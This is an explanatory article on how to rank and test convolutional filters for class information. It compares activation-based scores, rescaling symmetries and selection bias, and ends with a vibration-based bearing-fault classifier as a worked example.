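# Which convolutional filters carry class information, and how far activation-based inspection can be trusted

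## Filters, feature maps and the basic inspection procedure

A convolutional neural network (CNN) sorts images, sounds or other signals into classes by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which searches its input for many small patterns. Training on labelled examples sets these patterns, adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network is a large set of numbers that classifies well but is very hard to interpret.

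A common way to inspect a convolutional network is to record how strongly each filter responds to each class, pick out the strongest responders, and conclude that they carry the information about that class. The responses are easy to record, but the conclusion is harder to justify, because "carrying class information" can mean at least three things, and the responses are direct evidence for only one of them.

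A *filter* is a pattern detector in a convolutional layer. Papers also use the terms *channel*, *unit* and *neuron*, which usually mean the same thing for a convolutional layer.

### From a signal to a class

On a one-dimensional signal such as a sound recording, a filter is a short row of numbers, its weights. Take a signal of eight readings, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1. The network lays the filter over the first three readings, multiplies each reading by the weight that covers it, and adds up: (−1 × 0) + (2 × 0) + (−1 × 3) = −3. Then it moves the filter one step to the right and does the same again. Six positions fit, and they give

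−3, 6, −3, −1, 1, 0.

This sliding operation is convolution, and the row of results is the filter's *feature map*. The 6 marks the position where the filter sits squarely on the isolated spike. The flat run of ones at the end gives 0, so this filter picks out spikes and ignores a steady level. *Deep Learning-Based Classification of Cognitive and Resting States Using Electroencephalography Signals* (2026), which applies such filters to electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), describes the general rule. For a filter with k weights, the output at position i is

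yᵢ = w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖ₋₁xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ + b,

where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant, the bias, which training sets along with the weights (it is zero in the example).

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map. From the second layer on, each filter spans all the maps of the layer below, so a filter three steps wide on top of 16 maps has 48 weights. Such filters therefore detect combinations of the patterns found in the layer below, over a longer stretch of the original signal.

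A *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, usually follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. The example becomes 0, 6, 0, 0, 1, 0. *Pooling* then shortens the map. Max pooling over pairs keeps the larger number of each pair, which leaves 6, 0, 1 and makes the exact position of the spike matter less to later layers.

Many networks add a normalization step between the convolution and the ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed subtracting a mean from each filter's output, dividing by a standard deviation, and then applying a scale and a shift that the network learns. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a feature map share the same mean and standard deviation. During training, these come from the mini-batch, the small group of examples the network is processing. After training, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training data,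 so its output for an input depends only on that input.

*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes how the last stage of a network usually turns feature maps into class probabilities. The network averages each map of the last convolutional layer to one number, multiplies these numbers by a table of weights to get a score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some networks skip the averaging and feed every value from every map into the final layers as one long list.

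A network for images (a 2D CNN) works the same way, except that a filter is a small grid, say three by three, which slides across and down the picture, and its feature map is also a grid. According to *A convolutional neural network deep learning method for model class selection* (2025), the difference is that filters and feature maps are one-dimensional arrays in a 1D CNN and matrices in a 2D CNN. The difference is larger for someone inspecting the network, because they can lay a 2D feature map over the photograph and see that it responds strongly to a wheel. A 1D feature map is a curve plotted beneath the input signal, and few people can recognize an informative stretch of vibration by sight.

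### The inspection procedure

The basic procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the trained network in evaluation mode, the software setting for a network that is no longer learning.
2. Take a labelled set of inputs and run all of them through the network.
3. At a chosen layer, average each feature map to a single number. This is the filter's *activation* for that input.
4. Average the activations over all inputs of one class. This gives the filter's *class mean* for that class.
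5. Rank the layer's filters for each class, by class mean or by a score computed from the class means.
6. Repeat for every layer and every set of inputs.
7. Plot the feature maps of the top-ranked filters, averaged class by class.

Evaluation mode is essential when inspecting a network that uses batch normalisation. In *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, from the neural network library PyTorch, training mode normalises with the statistics of the current batch and evaluation mode with the stored ones. If an analyst feeds in one class at a time in training mode, the network subtracts each class's own mean from every filter's output, so before the ReLU each filter has exactly the same average for all classes. A filter that separated the classes perfectly would then appear not to distinguish them. Training mode also updates the stored statistics as data pass through, so the inspection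 would alter the network. Even in evaluation mode, the stored statistics describe the training data, and *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) warns that they can work poorly when new data come from different conditions. A shift in a filter's activations between two sets of recordings may therefore reflect a change of microphone or lighting rather than anything about the classes.

The average also depends on where the filter is read. In the worked example, the feature map averages exactly 0 before the ReLU, about 1.17 after it, and 2.33 after pooling. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) read after the ReLU, a common choice, and computed class means this way for all 224 filters of a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Averaging also discards the shape of the response. The maps 0, 6, 0, 0, 1, 0 and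 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 have the same mean, although the first has one strong peak and the second is weak and nearly uniform.

The analyst builds a "sub-model" that takes the network's ordinary input and stops at the chosen layer. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, did this at three depths in each of four standard image networks, in layers of 256 to 2,048 filters. They averaged the maps to get a matrix for each layer, with a row for every image and a column for every filter. They ranked filters by the variance of their activations and their correlation with the network's confidence, not by class means. They also caution that filters at different depths are different filters, even when they have the same number. An analyst can therefore compare how class-specific the filters are across layers, but cannot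 trace how one filter develops.

A filter does, by contrast, stay the same across sets of inputs, so repeating a measurement on new inputs is a real test. Researchers divide labelled data into *splits*. The training split sets the weights, the validation split guides choices such as when to stop training, and the test split is kept aside for the final score. A network can partly memorise its training inputs, so a filter may respond to a class more cleanly on those inputs than on new data. The filter that ranks highest for a class, out of 2,048, also probably owes some of its lead to the particular images in the set. The remedy is to choose filters on one set and measure them on another. Dalal and colleagues selected filters and proposed descriptions of them using 70 per cent of their images, then checked the descriptions on the remaining 30 per cent. Of 48,013 candidate links between a filter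 and a measurable image property, such as edge strength or texture, 13,164 (27.4 per cent) passed, and an analyst could not have told these from the rest without the check.

Plotting class-averaged feature maps works only if the inputs are aligned, as with centred portraits or signals that all begin at the same event. If one input produces the map 0, 6, 0, 0 and another produces 0, 0, 6, 0, their average is 0, 3, 3, 0, a low plateau that neither input produced. For photographs with the object anywhere in the frame, or recordings that start at an arbitrary moment, a few individual maps from each class show the filter's responses more accurately.

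### Where the practice comes from

This approach predates convolutional networks. In the 1950s and 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals simple shapes, and found cells that fired for an edge at a particular angle. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied a similar approach to large image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. For each feature map, they found the nine strongest responses in a set of images and traced them back to the pixels responsible. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and those in the fifth responded to whole objects such as dogs and keyboards. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked at classes rather than single images. They averaged every filter's responses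 over each of a thousand classes and displayed the result as a heat map, with classes as rows and filters as columns.

Applied papers now routinely include feature-map plots. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) displays the first 16 filters of each of eight layers for one photograph of a plant, and *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) does the same with 16 filters per layer for a network that classifies retinal scans. Both describe a progression from edges in the early layers to disease- or task-related regions in the late ones. Such plots can expose faults, and the retinal paper used them to check that none of its 128 displayed filters was dead. However, plots from a single image cannot establish that a filter is specific to a disease, because they don't show how it responds to other classes. The filters are also labeled by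 eye, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) had already named as a major limitation of the approach.

### Three meanings of "carries class information"

When a filter tops the list for a class, one can ask whether its response differs by class, whether the class can be predicted from that response, and whether the network uses the filter to make its prediction. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

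Class means show how a filter's response differs between classes, but a real difference can be nearly useless for telling the classes apart. Chouman and colleagues report that one first-layer filter has a mean response of 0.154 for automobiles, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. The automobile mean is 0.012 above the frog mean, but responses to individual automobile pictures have a standard deviation of 0.045, nearly four times that gap. If responses to frogs vary about as much, guessing "automobile" or "frog" from this filter's response to one picture would be little better than chance.

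Conversely, a filter can carry class information even when its mean activation is the same for both classes. For example, if a filter outputs 0 or 2 equally often on class A and always outputs 1 on class B, both class means are 1, but each output identifies the class.

To find out what can be read from a layer, researchers usually train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the class from a weighted sum of that layer's activations alone. Alsallakh and colleagues did this layer by layer and found that early layers already separate broad groups of classes almost as well as the network's output does, while finer distinctions need deeper layers. Probes can also recover properties other than class. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) used linear regression to recover the strength of particular brain rhythms from a network's convolutional activations. For one electrode,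 the regression accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the 10–12 Hz band and under 60 per cent in the 8–10 Hz band. Because a probe combines many filters, its success is little evidence about any single one. It also shows only that the information can be extracted from the layer, not that the network's later layers extract it.

How a filter affects the classification depends on what later layers do with its output. In a network that ends with averaging and a table of weights, a last-layer filter that averages 5 on dog pictures adds an average of 10 to their dog score if its weight for "dog" is 2. If the weight is 0 it adds nothing, and if the weight is negative it lowers the score, however high the filter ranks by activation. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test images and measured how the strongest fifth-layer feature map and the classifier's output changed. In a picture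 of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. These two pictures were chosen as illustrations, but they show that the most active filter need not be the one that most affects the classification.

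Testing whether a network uses a filter requires intervening on it. The usual method is *ablation*, which means fixing the filter's output, generally at zero, and counting how many of the network's answers change. The result still needs careful interpretation. Spielman and Zwolak point out that a trained network typically spreads its evidence for a class over many filters and layers, so ablating one filter may change nothing because others supply the same evidence.

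## Ranking filters by class, with a worked example

Ablating filters one at a time is slow in a network with thousands of them, so analysts usually rank the filters first and study only those at the top. The ranking depends on the score used. The example below uses an invented layer with four filters and three classes of images, A, B and C, with 100 images in each class. Each number is a filter's mean activation for one class, measured after the ReLU.

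| Filter | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| F2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| F4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

### Scores built from class means

The simplest score is the class mean. By this score, F1 is the most active filter for all three classes, and its mean for A is only 4 per cent above its mean for B.

Other papers use different measures of raw activity. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) ranks feature maps by their largest value. *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning via CNN Pattern Recognition on Enumerated Solutions* (2026), which looks for regularities in the solutions of constraint problems, ranks filters by how much their mean activation varies between inputs and keeps the top six in each of three layers. Raw activity can be informative, since the filters with small maxima in the keypoint network had mostly learned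 noise. But even the filters with large maxima did not respond consistently to one pattern.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a *selectivity index* from neuroscience that compares a filter's class means with each other:

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the filter's highest class mean and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. The four filters score as follows.

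- F1: (5.0 − 4.85) / (5.0 + 4.85) = 0.015
- F2: (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.80
- F3: (2.0 − 1.1) / (2.0 + 1.1) = 0.29
- F4: (0.01 − 0) / (0.01 + 0) = 1.0

This order is the reverse of the order by mean activation on class A. F4 gets a perfect score on very little evidence. If it outputs 1 on one picture of class A and 0 on the other 299 pictures, its class means are 0.01, 0 and 0.

The index stays between 0 and 1 only if no class mean is negative, so it suits activations read after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a highest class mean of 1.0 and a mean of −0.9 over the other classes would give 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. A filter that never fires gives 0 / 0, which Morcos and colleagues count as 0. They also caution that a filter with a little information about every class gets a low index. A filter with a high index can still respond strongly to other classes, as did an AlexNet unit once labelled a monarch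 butterfly detector.

F3 shows another weakness of the index. It barely responds to C and responds equally to A and B, which makes it a good detector of "not C", yet its index is only 0.29. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) computes the index separately for every class before taking the maximum. For F3 and class C this gives (0.2 − 2.0) / (0.2 + 2.0) = −0.82, a strong negative preference that is lost when only the maximum is kept.

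*Entropy over classes* uses the whole profile of class means. The analyst divides each mean by the sum of the filter's class means, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A filter that responds to a single class has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to three classes has log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. F4 has 0, F2 has 0.87, F3 has 1.23 and F1 has 1.58. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy H gives an effective number of classes, about 1.8 for F2 and 2.3 for F3. Entropy ranks the filters in the same order as the selectivity index, and F4's first place is again based on only one picture.

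### Scores that use individual responses

Class means leave out the variation within each class. Suppose the responses of F1, F2 and F3 have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.3 within every class. F1 then varies so little within each class that its small differences between classes become easy to detect.

A *standardised difference* divides the gap between means by the spread. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used this version to compare responses to faces and to other objects:

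d = (μ_A − μ_rest) / √((σ_A² + σ_rest²) / 2).

Here σ_A and σ_rest are the standard deviations over images of class A and over all other images, so σ_rest includes any differences between the other classes. For class A, F1 scores 2.4, F2 scores 2.0, F3 scores 1.3, and F4, which is active on only one image, scores 0.14. F1 ranks first again, this time because it is consistent rather than because its activations are large, and F2 now ranks above F3.

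Comparing one class with all the rest can still mislead. F1's mean for C is 4.9, and its mean over A and B together is also 4.9, so its standardised difference for C is zero. Yet C lies two standard deviations from A and two from B. Comparing the classes in pairs, with the common within-class standard deviation as the unit, brings this out:

| Pair of classes | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
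| A and C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 6 |

F3 is the best filter for recognising class C but does not help tell A from B. F1 had the worst selectivity index, but it is the only one of the three filters that helps distinguish every pair of classes.

A ReLU output cannot be negative, so F2's mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.4 on class B imply that many of its responses are at or near zero and a few are strong. For example, F2 could output 0 on 94 per cent of class B pictures and 1.7 on the remaining 6 per cent. It would then respond to those few pictures almost twice as strongly as to the average picture of class A.

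*Class correlation*, which Zhou and colleagues use alongside the selectivity index, compares a filter's activation a with the probability pₖ that the network gives to class k for the same image:

r = mean[(a − ā)(pₖ − p̄ₖ)] / (σ_a σ_p).

The bars mark averages over all images, and σ_a and σ_p are the two standard deviations. Since the score uses the network's predictions rather than the true labels, an image of B that the network classifies as A with high confidence counts towards A. If the network in the example always gave probability 1 to the correct class, the correlations for class A would be 0.74 for F1, 0.69 for F2, 0.47 for F3 and 0.08 for F4.

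| Score for class A | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.01 | F1 |
| Selectivity index | 0.015 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.0 | F4 |
| Entropy over classes (low is specific) | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1.23 | 0 | F4 |
| Standardised difference | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.14 | F1 |
| Class correlation | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.08 | F1 |

*Mutual information* measures how much a filter's output reduces uncertainty about the class, whatever the form of the relationship. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, sort each output into a few bins and count how often each bin occurs with each class. With T for the bin and Y for the class,

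I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y).

The first term is the entropy of the filter's output, not the entropy over classes described above. It measures only the output's variation, and Amjad and colleagues note that a filter's output can vary greatly in response to something irrelevant to the class. The second term, which the formula subtracts, is the variation that remains once the class is known.

Suppose one filter fires on every picture of A and no others, and another fires on every picture of A and B but never on C. Both have mutual information of 0.92 bits, because each separates one class perfectly from the other two, but their selectivity indices are 1.0 and 0.33, respectively.

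A filter's measured mutual information depends on how its outputs are binned. For ReLU networks, Amjad and colleagues used two bins, "silent" and "active", after finding that more bins changed little in their fully connected networks. In the worked example, F1 is always active, so these two bins would give it zero mutual information with class, even though its exact output separates A from B by four standard deviations.

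Mutual information also undervalues specialists when there are many classes. With a thousand equally common classes, a filter that fires on exactly one of them has about 0.01 bits of mutual information with the class label. Amjad and colleagues therefore also compute a *Kullback–Leibler selectivity*. For each class, they measure how far the filter's distribution of outputs departs from its distribution over all images, and they keep the largest value. The same filter scores about 10 bits on this measure. However, every filter in a layer could reach its highest value on the same easy class, and the top-ranked filters would then be no help with the other classes.

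No score for individual filters captures what they do together. Amjad and colleagues describe two on/off neurons where the class is 1 if exactly one is on. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it. Conversely, two neurons with identical outputs both rank high, although the second adds nothing to the first.

They also advise against comparing these scores across layers. In one set of their handwritten-digit networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron. A single ranking of the whole network would therefore have sorted the neurons mainly by layer, which is a good reason to rank within each layer, as the basic procedure does.

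### PCACE: using the whole feature map

*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) measures how closely a filter's whole feature map follows the network's score for a class, rather than averaging the map to one number.

1. Run a set of images through the network, usually all of the same class. The ImageNet experiments used 300 images per class.
2. For each image, store every value of the filter's feature map, along with the class score before the softmax. In the first layer of VGG-16, a well-known image network, a map has 224 × 224 = 50,176 values.
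3. Compress the map values with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between images as possible.
4. Apply *alternating conditional expectation* (ACE), a statistical method from 1985. ACE looks for a curve Θ that transforms the class score Y, and a curve φᵢ for each compressed value Xᵢ, so that Θ(Y) is as close as possible to φ₁(X₁) + … + φₚ(Xₚ). It adjusts some curves while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the error is small. It also keeps the variance of Θ(Y) at 1, since otherwise it could remove the error by making every curve flat.
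5. Take the absolute value of the correlation between the transformed score and the sum. This is the filter's PCACE value, between 0 and 1.

PCACE can detect a filter whose relationship to the class score is strong but nonlinear, because the curves it fits can bend. It also uses the whole activation map, so it can detect a filter whose response moves without changing its average.

Casacuberta and colleagues applied the method to every convolutional layer of VGG-16 for the class "Egyptian cat". No filter in the first layer had a value above 0.32, while the highest value in the last convolutional layer ("Features 28" in the software) was above 0.65. The lowest values tended to fall with depth, so the deep layers contained both the filters most closely tied to the cat score and some of those least closely tied to it.

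All 300 images show Egyptian cats, so these PCACE values measure how strongly a filter's response is associated with the cat score among cat pictures, not how well the filter separates cats from other things. A filter that responded identically to every cat, and never to anything else, would rank last because its response would not vary across the images. A similar effect may explain a result from the first layer of another network, ResNet-18, where the filter that consistently highlighted the cat ranked last and one that highlighted whatever was next to the cat ranked second. Casacuberta and colleagues also generated an artificial image to maximise the class score and recorded each filter's mean and maximum activation on it. Neither was correlated with the filter's PCACE value.

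ACE picks its curves to make the correlation as large as possible, so it will find some correlation even between unrelated quantities, and more when there are many compressed values and few images. The amount of chance correlation may also vary between layers, because VGG-16's maps shrink from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14 by the last convolutional layer. PCACE values may therefore not be comparable across layers, although Casacuberta and colleagues consider them comparable because they all lie between 0 and 1. Repeating the analysis with the class scores shuffled among the images would show how much of the 0.32 or the 0.65 is chance correlation.

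### Rescaling a filter without changing the network

Rankings by raw activation have a more basic problem. In many networks, the size of a filter's activations is partly arbitrary.

A filter with weights w and bias b has the feature map h = ReLU(w ∗ x + b) for input x, where ∗ is convolution. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c multiplies the value z before the ReLU by c at every position. This doesn't change which values are negative, so ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), and the new feature map is ch.

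In the next layer, each filter has some weights v that it applies to this map. Divide all of those weights by c. The contribution of the map to the next layer becomes

(v / c) ∗ (ch) = v ∗ h,

exactly as before. Every later activation and every output of the network is unchanged, for every possible input. Max pooling or average pooling between the layers makes no difference, since the maximum and the average of a map also become c times as large.

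Applying this rescaling to the worked layer, with c = 0.1 for F1 and c = 10 for F2, changes F1's class means to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.49, and F2's to 9, 1 and 1. The most active filter is now F2 for class A, F3 for class B and F2 for class C. With c = 1,000, the nearly inactive F4 would have a mean of 10 for class A, the highest of any filter. None of these changes affects the network's classifications. A tiny activation is therefore weak evidence that a filter is unimportant, because the next layer may multiply it by a large weight.

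The selectivity index does not change, because c cancels from its numerator and denominator. Entropy over classes, the standardised difference, class correlation and PCACE are unaffected for similar reasons, and so is mutual information when the bins are "silent" and "active". Class means, maxima and variances change, and the total size of a filter's weights, which some researchers use to predict the filter's importance, changes too.

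Batch normalisation changes where this rescaling can happen. If the network normalises between the convolution and the ReLU, the normalisation cancels any rescaling of the convolution's weights once it recomputes its stored statistics, but multiplying its own scale and shift by c has the same effect as before. If the network instead normalises each map after the ReLU, the next layer receives the same values whatever c is, and only an analyst who reads the map before normalisation sees a difference.

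In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) studied changes of this kind in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. They considered a broad class of smooth transformations that preserve the network's function whatever its weights are, and proved that every one is a combination of rescaling channels by positive factors and renumbering them.

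Some networks allow further changes that leave their function the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) examined networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than their task requires in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. In such a network, one can add neurons that don't affect the output, or replace one neuron with several copies that share its contribution to the output. In their example, two networks computing exactly the same function had almost unrelated patterns of similarity between their responses to different inputs.

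Training partly constrains the scale of each filter. Deng and colleagues explain that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes each filter's incoming and outgoing weights towards a balance. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, each feature's strength matches its contribution to the output in the version of a network with the smallest weights. Raw activity would be a better guide to a filter's contribution in such a network.

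Weight ranges can nevertheless differ greatly between channels in real networks. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) shows this in an early layer of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, after batch normalisation is merged into the convolution. These differences cause trouble when engineers convert a network to low-precision numbers to make it faster, so *Same, Same But Different* (2019) and *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) rescale the channels, using the property derived above. An analyst who listed the most active filters before and after this rescaling could get two different lists, even though the network's answers are identical.

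### Following filters across layers, networks and data splits

In an ordinary convolutional network, filters with the same number in different layers have no special relationship, because renumbering one layer's filters and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. If filter 7 ranks high for class A in three successive layers, the shared number is a coincidence.

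Residual networks are a partial exception because their shortcuts add a block's input to its output, channel by channel. When the shortcut is a plain copy, channel 7 after the block equals channel 7 before it plus the block's output for that channel, usually followed by a ReLU. The two channels share content, but the added part can be large enough to change what the channel responds to. The shortcut does not link filters inside the block in this way.

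*Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, Class Feature Pyramids, for tracing which filters in earlier layers feed class-related filters in later ones, in networks that classify video clips. The method starts from the predicted class and multiplies each channel's pooled activation in the last layer by that channel's weight for the class. It rescales the products to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the channels above a threshold. For each filter it keeps, it pools the filter's weights to one number per incoming channel, multiplies these by the incoming activations, and applies the threshold again. Repeating this gives a tree of filters reaching back towards the input. At a residual shortcut, the method passes the channel numbers through unchanged.

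Multiplying activations by outgoing weights helps because the factor c cancels, but pooling the weights loses information. If pooling means averaging, the spike detector with weights −1, 2, −1 pools to zero, and the trace would miss its input. The conclusions also depend on the threshold, which the user sets. In one kitchen clip, the network mistook the action "insert" for "put", and the traces for the two classes highlighted nearly the same regions. Stergiou and colleagues concluded that the filters that distinguished the two actions had fallen below the threshold.

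Filter numbers do not match between separately trained networks either. Training starts from random weights, so even if two networks learn similar filters, the filters will usually be in different orders. Deng and colleagues note that independently trained networks often arrive at rearranged copies of one solution, and that their channels must be matched up before the networks can be averaged. The filters themselves can also differ. *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning* trains three networks from different random starts and pools their candidate patterns, because each start gives a slightly different set of filters.

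Data splits are the simple case, because the network and its filter numbers stay fixed. The analyst ranks the layer's n filters on two splits and compares the lists. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each filter:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

when there are no ties. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. The same formula can compare two scores on one split. For class A in the worked layer, the ranking by class mean and the ranking by selectivity index have ρ = −1.

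Rank correlation covers the whole list, including filters nobody intends to study. If half of a layer is almost dead on both splits, those filters rank low both times and raise ρ, even if the order at the top changes completely. It is therefore useful to also measure top-k overlap, the number of filters that appear in both top-k lists divided by k. For a layer of n filters, two random rankings would have an overlap of k/n on average, which is about 4 per cent for the top 10 of 256 filters. The result can depend on k, so it is best to report the overlap for a few values of k.

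The overlap can also show that a ranking has little to do with class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured it for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly explain a classification. It compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for the network's first and second choices of class, and found that many widely used methods highlighted nearly the same pixels for both. Similarly, if the top-10 filter lists for different classes are almost the same, the ranking mostly reflects which filters are strong in general.

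High agreement between splits shows only that a ranking is repeatable. Ranking by class mean would put F1 first for every class on the training, validation and test splits, because its activations are large everywhere.

### Selection and chance

We can easily estimate how much of a top-ranked filter's score is due to the particular images in the set. Suppose a layer has 256 filters, none of which distinguishes A from B, and the analyst has 50 images of each class. Each filter's measured standardised difference will vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.2. If the filters vary independently, the highest of the 256 will be about 2.8 standard errors above zero, at 0.56. Reporting this value would suggest a moderate class preference, but the filter has none, and its standardised difference would average zero on new images.

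The selectivity index involves a second selection because it uses whichever class has the highest mean. If a filter's true mean is 1 for each of ten classes, and each measured class mean has a standard error of 0.1, the highest measured mean will typically be about 1.15 and the others will average 0.98, giving an index of about 0.08. That is five times the index of F1, which does have a class preference.

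*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this problem as circular analysis, or double dipping, in which a researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reusing data is not always wrong, and quotes a narrower condition under which the test is invalid, which is that its result would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect. It is therefore much safer to test for class differences in filters chosen by their average activation over all images, without looking at the labels, than in filters chosen by their class differences.

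Scoring the chosen filters on separate images removes the bias, provided the analyst chooses each filter's preferred class using only the first set. Baek and colleagues used 200 images per category to find units that preferred faces, then checked those units on new face images from four sources.

*Shuffled labels* show how high a score can get by chance. The analyst keeps the recorded activations, shuffles the class labels among the images, recomputes every filter's score and notes the highest one in the layer, then repeats this a thousand times. If the real highest score exceeds all but ten of the thousand shuffled ones, chance would produce a score that high about 1 per cent of the time. Shuffling preserves the number of filters, their scales and any similarities between them, so the test does not require the filters to be independent. When many inputs come from one longer recording, the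 analyst should shuffle their labels as a block. Otherwise the shuffled data will contain more independent examples than the real data, and the chance scores will be too low.

A filter can pass this test without having learned anything. One way to check for this is to compare against an *untrained network*, which has the same architecture but random weights. Baek and colleagues built 100 untrained copies of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, and looked for units in the fifth layer that responded significantly more to faces than to any other category. They counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit, giving 43,264 in the layer. They found 250 face-preferring units on average, while chance would account for at most about 43 at their significance threshold of 0.001. These units also preferred the new face images, and their index was well above the value for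 shuffled responses.

Random filters respond differently to images that look different, and faces look different from chairs and flowers. Baek and colleagues also found selective units in untrained networks for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports object-selective units in a search over nine categories. When Baek and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with a face category added, the units that preferred faces became more selective but fewer. The number of class-selective units is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

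An untrained network can beat a trained one on other measures too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar responses in both. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.034 higher than a network trained in the standard way.

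The untrained baseline needs to go through the same procedure as the trained network. Baek and colleagues found that units at different positions of the same feature map had different preferences, and that no single filter produced most of the face-selective units. Averaging each map to one number could cancel much of this selectivity, so their count of 250 units does not indicate how many whole filters in an untrained AlexNet would appear to prefer faces.

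## A bearing-fault classifier on raw vibration signals

Vibration recordings suit the inspection procedure unusually well because engineers can calculate some of the frequencies a damaged machine part should produce and compare a filter with them. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) described an early and influential example, a 1D CNN called WDCNN that diagnoses bearing faults.

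A ball bearing lets a shaft turn on balls that run between an inner and an outer ring (the races). The recordings come from a motor test rig at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), where researchers machined pits into bearings and measured the vibration 12,000 times a second. The classifier, WDCNN, takes a segment of 2,048 readings, about 0.17 seconds, and assigns it to one of ten conditions. One condition is a healthy bearing, and each of the other nine is a pit 0.007, 0.014 or 0.021 inches across in a ball, the inner race or the outer race.

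The first layer has 16 filters, each 64 readings wide. They move 16 readings at a time and produce 16 feature maps of 128 values each. Four more convolutional layers follow, with filters three steps wide. Zhang and colleagues made the first filters wide to suppress high-frequency noise. When they added noise to the test signals, widening these filters from 16 to 112 readings raised the average accuracy from 55 to 91 per cent. On clean signals, a network trained on 19,800 segments classified all 750 test segments correctly.

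### Four pictures of the trained network

Zhang and colleagues first plotted the weights of the 16 wide filters and the frequencies to which each responds. The shapes vary a lot, and two look like sine waves. All 16 respond mainly to low and intermediate frequencies, and most concentrate on one or two. This is the most reliable of their four visualizations because it depends only on the weights, not on which example was chosen. It supports claims about which frequencies each filter passes in this one trained network, but not about class, because the weights don't show which bearing conditions produce those frequencies.

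The second picture shows the first-layer feature maps for one segment of each condition. The maps differ, and damaged bearings activate more positions than the healthy one does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first layer has learned features that discriminate between faults. But with one segment per condition, a reader cannot tell whether the differences come from the conditions or from ordinary variation between segments. Class means and standardised differences for all 16 filters, computed from the test set's 75 segments per condition, would have been much better evidence. The extra activity for damaged bearings also does little to tell the nine faults apart.

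For the third picture, they plotted the feature maps of all five convolutional layers for a healthy segment and for one with a 0.014-inch inner-race fault. The maps differ more visibly in the deeper layers, but again the comparison uses only one segment of each kind. Visible differences are also a poor guide to what a layer contains. The deep layers compute their maps from the shallow ones, so whatever distinguishes the two segments in the deep layers was already present in the shallow ones in a less visible form.

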